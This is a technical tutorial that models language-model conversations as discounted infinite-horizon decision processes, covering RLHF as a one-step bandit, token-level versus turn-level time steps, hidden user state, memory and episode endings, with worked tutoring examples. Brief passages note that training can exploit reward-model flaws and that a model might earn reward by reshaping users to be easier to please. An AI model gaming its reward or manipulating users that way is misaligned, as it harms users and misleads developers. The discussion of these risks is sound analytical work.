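# Modelling language-model interaction as a discounted infinite-horizon decision process

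## The parts of a decision process and how a conversation fits them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step, a decision maker observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The process then moves to a new state, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour by trial and error, usually starts from this model. An MDP can also describe a conversation with a language model. The text so far is the state, the model's reply is the action, and the user's response leads to the next state.

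A conversation has no preset number of turns, so the version of the model that fits it has an infinite horizon, meaning that no step is the last. It also has a discount factor, a number that makes each later reward count for a little less so that the infinite sum of rewards stays finite. The standard method for training chatbots on human judgments scores only one reply to one prompt. Whether a developer would gain anything by counting later turns depends on how the conversation is modelled.

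### The five parts

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines a discounted infinite-horizon MDP by five parts, (S, A, P, r, γ). *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) matches the first four to the workings of a dialogue agent. The discount factor, γ, has no counterpart in the conversation because the developer chooses it.

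| Part | Meaning | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| S, the states | Every situation the process can be in | The text of the conversation so far |
| A, the actions | Everything the decision maker can do | The model's reply, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| P, the transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and action | How users respond to the reply |
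| r, the reward | A number for taking a given action in a given state | Feedback, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down |
| γ, the discount factor | A number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay | How much later rewards count against the present one |

The word "Markov" carries an assumption. Given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to a forecast of the next state:

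P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not satisfy the Markov assumption exactly. A user may remember last week's chat or have slept badly, and neither fact is in the text. How badly the assumption fails depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Chen and colleagues also hold P and r constant over time, so a given transcript must lead to the same distribution of responses whenever it occurs.

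The policy, π(a | s), is the rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of action a in state s. A language model is already a policy. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text before it, and multiplying these probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, as the probability of the opening state multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and by the transition probability for each change of state. In a conversation, the developer can change the policy by training it, but the transition probabilities depend on the users, and nobody has a formula for them.

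### Return, value and advantage

The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there on, each weighted by its discount:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If a conversation has a reward of 1 every turn forever and γ = 0.9 per turn, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. When every reward is between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which Chen and colleagues call the effective horizon because it reflects how far ahead rewards still matter.

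Users are unpredictable and models sample their replies at random, so the same transcript can lead to many different returns. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state when the model follows its policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the average return when the model first gives one particular reply and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the gap between them, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* gives as

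A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V, Q and the advantage are all defined for a particular policy. V is the average of Q over the policy's choices, so the advantages in any state average to zero under that policy, and a reply has a positive advantage only if its Q is higher than the average for the model's replies in that state.

An infinite sum is awkward to work with. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from Richard Bellman, replaces it with a single step:

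V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here E is the average over the reply a, which comes from the policy, and the next state s′, which comes from the user. The value of a conversation is, on average, this turn's reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

In an invented example, a model is equally likely to ask what a piece of code is for, which earns a reward of 0.5, or to provide a finished program, which earns 1. The discount factor is 0.9 per turn. If the model asks, the user either explains the purpose, with probability 0.8, leading to a state with value 4, or loses patience, with probability 0.2, leading to a state with value 1. The expected value of the next state is 3.4, so asking has Q = 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.56. If the model provides the program, the next state has value 2, so Q = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The value of the current state is the average of the two Q-values, 3.18, so the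 advantage is +0.38 for asking and −0.38 for providing the program. Training that makes replies with positive advantage more likely would make the model more likely to ask, even though the program earns twice the immediate reward.

A second form of the equation describes the best possible policy instead of a given one. It takes the maximum over the next action a′ where the first form takes an average:

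Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Exactly one function satisfies this equation, and at least one policy achieves it from every state at once. When two guesses for Q are substituted into the right-hand side and the results are subtracted, the immediate rewards cancel, and the largest gap between the guesses shrinks to at most γ times its former size. There can therefore be only one solution, and repeating the substitution from any starting guess converges to it. By Chen and colleagues' bound, reducing an error from 10 to 0.01 takes at most about 70 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 690 at γ = 0.99.

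That bound does not depend on the number of states, but the work in each round does, because a round visits every state and every action. In a conversation, no computer can go through every possible transcript, so developers have to estimate values from samples instead of using the textbook method.

### One reply as the whole problem

The usual pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. A developer first fine-tunes a pretrained language model on example replies. People then compare alternative replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. For a prompt x and reply y, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),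 where r is the reward model's score, KL is a standard measure of how far the trained model's distribution π is from the starting model's distribution π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without the penalty, training can find replies that exploit the reward model's flaws and are no better for anyone. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, popularised the method with InstructGPT. People preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By Lambert's count, training used roughly 10,000 example replies, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

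The pipeline leaves out most of the MDP's structure. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe it as a degenerate decision process in which the state is a single prompt, the action is one complete reply, and the episode ends after one step, with γ = 1. Lambert describes it the same way. Developers draw prompts from a dataset, and the model's reply has no influence on which prompt comes next. This kind of one-step problem is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, with the prompt as the context. The term γV(s′) disappears from the Bellman equation, so Q(s, a) equals r(s, a). With the invented numbers above, this reverses the ranking, and the finished program now comes first, by 1 to 0.5.

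A prompt may contain several earlier turns, so the bandit can account for the past but not the future. For many requests, this omission matters little. In Liu and colleagues' running example, a person asks who the president of South Africa is. One reply names Jacob Zuma, and the other, which the person preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources. The person may well leave after that, so there would be no later turns to count. The bandit is also practical because a developer can generate and score thousands of replies with no user present.

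It fits much worse when a reply changes what the user knows, wants or asks next. Gilbert and colleagues argue that one cannot meaningfully separate a chatbot's reply from the long exchange around it, and that the reply's influence on the user may last well afterwards. They offer this as a reason to document deployed systems, but they do not measure it. If they are right even some of the time, a score for the reply alone leaves out part of its effect.

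Zhang and colleagues contrast the one-step problem with "agentic" training, in which a model works through many steps and later rewards are discounted. They divide actions into text and structured actions such as tool calls, and they treat text as leaving the environment unchanged. This is reasonable enough for an agent that queries a search engine, but a tutor acts almost entirely through text, and that text changes the student. To fit a conversation, their formulation has to include the user in the environment.

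### Dialogue systems before language models

Researchers modelled dialogue as a decision process long before anyone trained a chatbot with RLHF. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert proposed treating the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem. They argued that any such system is a sequential decision process with states, actions and a strategy. With some assumptions about transitions and costs, it becomes an MDP, and an algorithm can then learn the strategy from data, which designers of the time usually drew by hand as a flow chart.

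Speech recognition errors are a problem for a plain MDP, which assumes that the system knows the current state. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts word error rates at 15% to 30% in places such as cars and public spaces, so a system that trusted the recognised words was often working from the wrong state. The paper instead uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state is hidden and the system keeps a probability for each state it might be in, updating these probabilities after every utterance. When a caller repeats a request, the probability of the correct state gradually rises, provided the right words keep appearing among the recogniser's guesses.

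Young and colleagues compared dialogue systems on simulated users asking about hotels, restaurants and bars in a fictitious town, using 5,000 dialogues for each data point. The reward was 20 for a successful dialogue, minus its length in turns. At low error rates, a hand-written system did as well as the POMDP systems. As errors rose, it fell behind, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning outperformed a hand-written policy that used the same hidden-state tracking. Simulated users are easier to handle than real ones, but the POMDP systems also held up better under heavy noise in a live trial on Pittsburgh bus information.

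These problems were small by present standards, but even a moderately sized system could have more than 10 billion states, too many to solve exactly. Some of the other modelling decisions look odd next to a modern chatbot. Subtracting one point per turn favours short calls, which suits a bus timetable service but would suit a tutor badly. One of the main designs normally assumed that the caller's goal stayed the same throughout, so the system had to discover the goal and could not influence it. Rewards were also hard to obtain. Young and colleagues note that when a system asked callers whether they had got everything they asked for, many would say yes just to be polite.

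### A tutoring example

A much smaller example shows the trade-off between reward now and reward on later turns. A language model tutors one student over an infinite sequence of turns, and each turn is one step. The student is either unskilled or skilled, and begins unskilled. The tutor can give an unskilled student the answer, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves the student unskilled. Or the tutor can ask a guiding question, which earns 0 and makes the student skilled with probability 1/2. If the question fails, the student stays unskilled. Once skilled, the student never loses the skill, and every turn earns a reward of 2 whatever the tutor does.

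| Student now | Tutor's action | Reward this turn | Student next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | Give the answer | 1 | Unskilled |
| Unskilled | Ask a guiding question | 0 | Skilled with probability 1/2, otherwise unskilled |
| Skilled | Anything | 2 | Skilled |

A question that works still gets a reward of 0 on its own turn, and the rewards of 2 begin on the next turn. These rules specify the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, but not γ. Rewards here go up to 2, so the return can reach 2/(1−γ), twice the earlier bound.

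The example is easy to model because the tutor can tell immediately whether the student has the skill, and nobody disputes what a turn is worth. With real users, a developer has to work out both the user's state and what each turn is worth.

### The choices to make

Anyone who models a real conversation in this way, or judges someone else's attempt, has to settle the following, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

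1. The time step, which can be one token or one full turn.
2. The state: the whole transcript, a summary of it, or something about the user that the transcript does not contain.
3. The ending. Can the conversation finish, and what does finishing pay?
4. The discount factor, once it is clear what a "step" of delay means.
5. The source of the reward, such as comparisons of single replies, comparisons of whole conversations, or feedback that arrives after the consequences are known.
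6. The training method, and in particular how it credits a reply for something that happened several turns later.
7. A final check on whether the trained model earns its reward by serving users or by changing them into people who are easier to please.

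## Defining the time step, the state and the user's part

A conversation in which a model gives ten replies of 200 tokens each can count as 2,000 steps, ten steps or one, depending on whether a step is a token, a reply or the whole conversation. This choice determines what an action is, when the user enters the process, and what effect a discount factor such as 0.99 has.

### Three sizes of step

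When the step is a token, the state is all the text so far, including the unfinished reply, and the action is the next token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the transition as concatenation, so the next state is the current text with the new token added to the end. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard formulation and notes that the only randomness is then in the model's choice of tokens.

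*Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) extends the formulation from a single reply to a dialogue. Every transition is certain until the model emits the token that ends its reply. The user then answers, and the answer becomes part of the state. The model cannot predict the answer with certainty, which is why *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents over several turns, describes token-level transitions in multi-turn settings as non-deterministic. In the ten-reply conversation, 1,990 of the 2,000 transitions are certain and the other ten depend on the user.

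When the step is a turn, the state is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and the action is the model's complete reply. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. Every transition includes a response from outside the model, so it can be random. The same language model can serve as the policy whether the step is a token or a turn.

The whole conversation can also be a single step. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for language-model agents, describes this as treating the entire interaction as one action. That action includes text the model did not write, such as a search tool's output or a user's message, so developers exclude this text when they compute the training loss. There is no next state, so the problem is again a contextual bandit, as in RLHF, except that the action is a whole conversation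 instead of a single reply.

| | Token | Turn | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far, including the unfinished reply | The text up to the user's latest message | The opening prompt |
| Action | One token | One complete reply | Everything the model writes |
| Transition | Certain inside a reply, random when the user answers | Includes the user's answer every time | None |
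| Reward | Usually on the last token of a reply | After a reply, or only after the last one | One score at the end |

The one-step view of a conversation is popular because it suits Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and scores each against the group's average. Scoring each turn this way would require sampling several continuations from every turn, so the number of samples would grow exponentially with the number of turns. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the one-step view has drawbacks. It fixes the discount factor γ at 1, which removes any incentive to finish sooner, and it penalizes a good reply in a failed conversation as much as the reply that caused the failure.

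Changing the time step from a turn to a token need not change the reward. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a method that works at both levels, assigns a turn's reward to the whole reply at the turn level and to the reply's last token at the token level, with zero on the tokens before it. Standard RLHF also puts the reward model's score on the last token, although Rafailov and colleagues note that each earlier token also carries its share of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

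*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in training, models a single piece of reasoning token by token and an agent's interaction with its environment turn by turn, and adds segments as a level between the two. The turn is the natural unit for describing a conversation, since the user acts only between turns. The token remains important for training because the model produces its replies one token at a time.

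### Why RLHF has a γ of 1 and a γ of 0

Published descriptions of RLHF appear to contradict each other about the discount factor. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put it at 1, which gives later rewards full weight. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, write that RLHF for multi-turn chatbots effectively sets it to 0, so that later rewards are ignored.

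Both descriptions are correct because they refer to different time steps. Lambert and Calandra treat each token as a step, and the episode ends after the last token of the reply. Training applies no discount within a reply, so if the reward model scores the reply 0.8, every token receives credit for the full 0.8. Lambert explains that developers choose γ = 1 so that the algorithm treats all the tokens as part of the same action.

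Knox and colleagues count turns. They treat a complete reply as the action and the human as the environment, and they regard the choice of one token after another as a separate problem that involves no interaction with anybody. On their count, the process continues after the reply, and RLHF ignores everything that follows. That is the same as multiplying it by zero. (They go on to question whether human comparisons measure reward in the first place.)

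With separate symbols for the two discounts, standard RLHF has γ_token = 1 and γ_turn = 0, and the return from a reply is

G = r₀ + 0·r₁ + 0·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the score for the reply and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from later turns. In the tutoring example, giving the answer scores 1 and asking a guiding question scores 0. A tutor trained in this way gives the answer on every turn, whichever of the two descriptions its developer prefers. The question's chance of raising every later reward to 2 has no weight.

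Rafailov and colleagues call it an "interesting contradiction" that RLHF learns its reward as a bandit problem, treating the whole reply as one action, but then optimises it token by token. Within a single reply, the objective is the same either way, because the undiscounted token rewards add up to the reply's score and the token-level drift penalties add up to the penalty for the whole reply.

Training with γ = 1 can still take the future into account. When the whole conversation is one action, γ is also 1, and the rewards from all turns count equally. The dialogue model of Hong and colleagues places its reward at the end of the dialogue, so with γ = 1 per token, even the first word of the first reply would receive full credit for the outcome. RLHF is short-sighted because its episode stops after one reply. To interpret "γ = 1" in a paper, a reader therefore also needs to know what a step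 is and where the episode ends.

### The transcript as the state

When each time step is one turn, the state is usually the transcript of all messages so far. *DRIFT* (2026), which presents a method for training models to correct their answers over several turns, uses this state and describes the Markov property as holding strictly. Gilbert and colleagues, however, say that language models are not exactly Markovian.

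The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Any process is Markov if the state is the entire recorded history, however erratic the user, because no earlier record is left that could improve a forecast. The Markov property is therefore little evidence of how well the transcript explains what the user does next. *DRIFT* also deals with an easier case than a chat. It assumes a fixed feedback message, so the model's answer determines the next state.

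A drawback of this definition is that no state recurs within a conversation, because each turn adds text to the transcript. States also rarely repeat across conversations after the opening. Yang and colleagues put the vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of open models, at 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹ different ten-token sequences. An algorithm that kept a separate estimate for each transcript would almost never encounter the same one twice, and nothing it learned from one would help with another.

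Developers therefore train a critic, a neural network that takes a transcript and predicts the return from that point on. Its prediction for a new transcript depends on what it learned from similar ones. If students who ask "so I divide first?" usually make progress soon afterwards, the critic can assign a higher value to a new conversation where a student asks a similar question. It can also misjudge a conversation because of similarities that have no bearing on the return.

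Some methods for training agents rely on repeated states. GiGPO, as Li and colleagues describe it, merges identical states to compare the actions taken from them. This works on a shopping site, where the same page comes up often, provided that the state is the page. If the state is the full transcript, two visits to the same page count as different states because their histories differ, so GiGPO cannot merge them.

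### What the transcript leaves out

The user's knowledge, mood and goals influence what happens next, but the model can observe only the messages, so a conversation is a partially observable process. For example, a student who has understood a lesson and one who is pretending to out of politeness can produce the same transcript. Young and colleagues used this kind of process to model telephone systems that made errors in recognising callers' speech. A chatbot receives the user's exact words but still has to infer the user's knowledge, mood and goals from them.

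The tutoring example becomes partially observable if the tutor can no longer see whether the student has the skill. After one guiding question, the probability that the student is skilled is 1/2. Suppose that a skilled student then writes "I see" 90% of the time and an unskilled one 60% of the time. When the tutor reads "I see", the probability of skill rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

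Nothing else in the transcript shows whether the question works for this student. In another class, where it works for only one student in five, the same exchange gives a probability of about 0.27 that it does. The transcript's value is lower there because a smaller share of the students who produce it will go on to earn rewards of 2. A transcript therefore has a fixed value and fixed transition probabilities only if the mix of users is stable, and a developer's estimates from one group can be wrong for another.

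Hong and colleagues use a hidden-parameter MDP, in which an extra parameter, z, represents the user's hidden traits. Each user has their own z, which affects both how they respond and what earns a reward. For a travel agent, z would include the customer's budget and interests. The agent does not have to estimate z explicitly, since a language model can infer it from the conversation. A fixed z works well for lasting traits, but a student's skill or a customer's patience can change during the conversation, partly because of what the language model says. The hidden part of the decision process then has to change as well.

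Hidden information also makes clarifying questions worthwhile. Suppose half of all customers want a beach holiday, half want mountains, and the conversation ends once the agent suggests an itinerary. A correct suggestion earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so an immediate guess is worth 0.5. A question earns 0 now but leads to a correct suggestion on the next turn, so it is worth 0.9 when the per-turn discount factor γ is 0.9, and nothing when γ is 0. Hong and colleagues argue that this is why a model trained on single replies guesses when it should find out more.

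Raters could avoid the problem by giving a good question a high score in its own right. They would then have to judge which questions will help before seeing the answers. This is easy enough in the beach and mountains example, but the benefit of a tutor's question may only become clear several exercises later.

### Truncated context and memory

Some of the recorded text may not reach the model either, because its context window limits how much it can read at once. Gilbert and colleagues treat the conversation as the state and the part that fits in the window as the model's observation. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message, and 200 messages later that message no longer fits. The model now reads the same text as it would for a user without the allergy, but the two users will react very differently to a recipe for almond cake. A truncated transcript is not Markov even in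 form, since the missing message would improve the forecast of the user's reaction.

Developers can compress the history instead of cutting it off. Yang and colleagues describe one method that periodically summarises the interaction and restarts from the original prompt plus the summary, and another that erases intermediate reasoning once the model has finished with it. *GEM* lets the developer choose whether the model sees only the latest output from the environment, all the earlier outputs, those outputs together with the model's own actions, or a summary. Each of these saves space, but a compressed history, like a window, is an inadequate state if it omits a fact the model needs, such as the allergy.

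Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, propose training the summary itself. They begin with a process in which the next observation and the reward may depend on the entire history. A chatbot is their illustration: a reply such as "yes" means nothing without the question before it. Their agent keeps a summary Sₜ, which it updates at each step from the previous summary, its last action and the new observation Oₜ. It then chooses its action Aₜ from the summary alone. For the infinite-horizon discounted case, they prove that the gradient of the expected return J, the direction in which to adjust the agent's parameters, is

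∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Gₜ ∇ log π(Sₜ, Aₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ) ]

Here Gₜ is the discounted return from step t, and π is the probability of writing that summary and then taking that action. An update reinforces the summary and the action in proportion to Gₜ. If remembering the allergy leads to better rewards 200 messages later, training makes the agent more likely to keep it in the summary. The probabilities of the user's responses do not appear in the formula because they do not depend on the parameters that training adjusts, so the developer can train the agent on sampled conversations without a model of the user.

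The theorem's guarantee weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. The convergence bound in Kar and colleagues grows with (1−γ)^−3.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of updates. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound about 3,200 times larger, and cancelling that increase takes ten million times as many updates. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real training may do much better. Kar and colleagues also tested the method on five small control problems, none of which involves language. The problems include a maze, machine repair and the planning of medical treatment. They compared it with two methods that train the summary to predict future observations. Over ten runs per problem, their method had the highest median score at its best checkpoint on all five, though its learning curves fluctuated more on some of them.

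Memory across sessions extends the state beyond a single transcript. If a chatbot stores notes about its users, Tuesday's conversation depends on what the model and the user wrote on Monday, so the state must include the notes as well as the new message. Even without stored notes, the user remembers Monday, so the same opening message can come from a newcomer or from someone the model misled the day before. In both cases, a reply affects later conversations, so new prompts depend on the model's earlier replies, whereas in standard RLHF they arrive independently of them.

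### Training by token and by turn

Li and colleagues tested whether using tokens or turns as the time step affects training. They used Proximal Policy Optization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, which estimates advantages with a critic and limits how far each update can move the policy. Their token-PPO takes a value from the critic at every token, while their turn-PPO takes one value per turn, just before the reply, and gives the entire reply a single advantage. Both use the same amount of compute.

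They object to the token version because its transitions are uneven. Each step within a reply adds a single token to the state, but between replies a whole block of outside text arrives at once. They argue that a critic trained on such transitions settles towards an averaged value and produces less accurate advantages, whereas at the turn level every transition has the same form.

The experiments covered two tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model searches for a product that fits a description, picks options such as size and colour, and buys it. In Sokoban, a puzzle, the model pushes boxes onto targets, receives a small penalty for each move and cannot undo its mistakes. The experiments used small Qwen models from Alibaba, and the table gives their average rewards.

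| Model and task | Turn-PPO | Token-PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B on WebShop | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, reasoning off | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, reasoning on | 0.55 | 0.54 | Training crashed |
| Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban | 2.29 | 1.93 | Training crashed |
| Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban | 3.74 | 2.90 | Training crashed |

Turn-PPO had the highest average in all five settings. On WebShop it beat token-PPO by only 0.01 to 0.03, which could easily be noise given a single average for each setting. The improvement on Sokoban was much larger, about 19% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one.

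GRPO's crashes suggest that giving every turn the same credit is risky. Li and colleagues blame this uniform credit and the high variance of estimates based on sampled attempts. They tried three remedies on WebShop, including more varied batches and no drift penalty, but none prevented a crash. The results in *GEM* also suggest that uniform credit is risky, since GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn problems but fell behind on number-guessing and Sudoku games, which give a reward at every turn.

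It is harder to tell how much of turn-PPO's advantage over token-PPO comes from a better critic, because the two differ in other ways. Turn-PPO applies PPO's limit on updates to whole replies, so training skips an entire reply if the policy has shifted too far on it. The two also differ in discounting. Li and colleagues found that γ = 0.99 worked well per turn, but they had to leave γ at 1 at the token level. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten turns away keeps about 90% of its weight under per-turn discounting, while a reward 3,000 tokens away keeps less than a trillionth under per-token discounting.

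A later comparison suggests that developers can combine turn-level and token-level advantages instead of choosing between them. In the *VETTA* experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of the two had a higher average success rate than the same model trained on either alone, both on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The mixture starts with the advantage of the whole reply and adds each token's deviation from the average of the reply's token-level advantages. The token-level estimates therefore change how the tokens share the reply's credit without changing how much the reply gets. For example, if a reply has an advantage of 0.5 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the deviations are −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, and the tokens receive 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, which still average 0.5.

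The error bars in that comparison come from sampling each trained model three times, so they do not measure how much the result would change if the training were repeated. A more basic limitation of all these experiments is that their environments, a shop, a puzzle and a simulated kitchen, lack the moods and limited patience of a human user. The experiments are decent evidence about how to assign credit over several turns, but they do not show how well a critic can predict the return from a conversation with a person.

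### Signs of a poor choice

Developers can often detect when information is missing from the proposed state. They can train one network to predict the user's next message, or the eventual return, from the proposed state, and a second network to make the same prediction from that state plus whatever it omits, such as truncated messages or notes from earlier sessions. If the second network predicts clearly better on new conversations, the proposed state is inadequate. This test cannot detect missing facts that nobody recorded, but one warning sign of them is a critic that predicts well for one group of users and badly for another with very similar transcripts.

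The critic's errors can also indicate a problem with the time step. Error normally rises somewhat after a user's message, because the message adds new information. If a token-level critic is accurate inside replies but consistently too high or too low across the boundary between turns, the uneven transitions are a likely cause, and a turn-level critic is worth trying. Training that works at γ = 1 but fails at γ = 0.99 suggests that the steps are too short for the discount.

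If the time step is so long that the whole conversation is one action, a mistake in a successful conversation receives the same credit as the replies that corrected it, so the model may keep making the mistake even as its average score improves. If a model keeps guessing when one question would have settled the matter, the developer should check whether the episode ends before the user's answer can lead to any reward.

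## Deciding whether and how the conversation ends

A conversation can have a fixed number of turns, as in a free trial that allows ten messages. It can end at a time nobody knows in advance, as most chats do when users have what they came for or give up. It can also go on without end, or at least without an ending that a developer could usefully plan for, as when someone writes to a companion chatbot every day for years. The kind of ending can change which reply is best, even if the user and the rewards stay the same.

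### Endings inside an endless process

Modellers can represent a conversation that ends as an infinite-horizon process by adding an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and in which every reward is zero. The process moves there when the user closes the chat or the last permitted turn is over. A conversation with rewards of 1, 1 and 1 then has the infinite reward sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …, and at γ = 0.9 per turn its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, whether the sum stops after three turns or continues through the zeros. The infinite-horizon equations therefore apply to the conversation without modification.

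*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gets the same return without the extra state. The process goes straight from the last turn of one conversation to the first turn of the next, and the discount factor for that transition is 0, so rewards from the next conversation don't count towards the return of the previous one. This requires a discount factor γ(s, a, s′) that can differ between transitions.

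### Deadlines and the turns remaining

A fixed deadline complicates the state. Suppose the tutor in the tutoring example has a set number of turns with the student and applies no discount, which is possible because a finite number of rewards has a finite sum. The best choices come from backward induction. This method starts at the last turn, after which everything is worth zero, and uses the values for each turn to calculate those for the turn before. For a student who is still unskilled, the values are:

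| Turns left | Give the answer now | Ask a guiding question now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Answer |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Answer |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Question |
| 5 | 5.5 | 6.25 | Question |

With two turns left, the tutor should give the answer, because the student could use a newly learned skill only once. With five left, the tutor should ask a question instead. The student's state is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on that state cannot be right in both. Chen and colleagues therefore define a separate policy and value function for each step of a finite-horizon process.

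Without a deadline, the future from a given state looks the same on turn 3 as on turn 300. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey focused on systems that interact with people, describes this as a simplification because a discounted infinite-horizon process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that face a deadline but cannot tell how much time is left. In their simplest example, the agent can stay put for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that doesn't know the time can do no better than to never jump. They also trained agents with PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input.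 This input improved performance on several tasks, and with γ = 1 the agents without it often failed badly.

A language model that reads the full transcript can count the turns so far, and Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough if the limit is fixed. If free users get ten messages and paying users get fifty, the transcript may not show which limit applies, so the developer should add it to the state.

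### Limits that exist only in training

A developer who trains a tutor on simulated students might stop each conversation after ten turns to save computing time, although real students could continue. If the training code treats the cut-off as an ending, the model learns to tutor as if every conversation ends after turn ten. Pardo and colleagues saw a similar effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learned to throw itself forward and fall just before time ran out. This added a little distance but would be a poor way to keep moving.

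Their remedy is to use the critic's estimate of what would have followed the cut-off. The target for the last step's value is the reward r at a real ending, but r + γV(s′) at a cut-off, as on any other step. In the tutoring example with γ = 0.9 per turn, the value of having a skilled student is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If a guiding question succeeds on the tenth simulated turn, the correct target is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Code that treats the cut-off as an ending sets the target to 0, so the critic learns that a successful question has no value. With the remedy, a Hopper trained on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps.

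Bootstrapping at a cut-off may work less well for conversations. Hopper's posture at a cut-off resembles postures from the middle of other episodes, so the training data cover what comes next. But if every training conversation stops after ten turns, the data include nothing that follows a ten-turn transcript, and the critic's estimate V(s′) is an extrapolation. Letting some conversations run longer would provide some of the missing data.

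### Discounting as a random ending

Suppose that after each turn a conversation continues with probability c, whatever the transcript contains, and otherwise ends. The first turn always takes place, the second takes place with probability c, the third with probability c², and so on. Turns that do not take place pay nothing, so the expected sum of rewards, with no discounting at all, is

E[r₀] + cE[r₁] + c²E[r₂] + …

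where each average covers the conversations that reach that turn. This is the discounted return with γ = c. If the developer also discounts by γ, the reward t turns ahead has weight cᵗ × γᵗ = (cγ)ᵗ, so the overall discount factor is cγ.

The expected number of turns is 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1−c), which equals the effective horizon when γ = c. At c = 0.9, conversations last ten turns on average. Gazi and colleagues therefore describe discounting as a softened deadline.

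Because of this equivalence, a developer can count departures twice by discounting for them in real conversation logs, which already end when users leave. If 90% of users continue after each turn and the developer also applies γ = 0.9 to allow for departures, the overall factor is 0.81 and the effective horizon shrinks from 10 turns to about 5.3. A discount of 0.9 would be right for a simulator whose users never leave.

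Using a single γ also treats c as the same for every user. Suppose half of all users continue with probability 0.5 after each turn and the other half with probability 0.95. The average probability of continuing after the first turn is 0.725, and a constant factor of 0.725 gives the eleventh turn a weight of 4%. But about 30% of conversations reach that turn, because nearly all the users who remain are from the second group.

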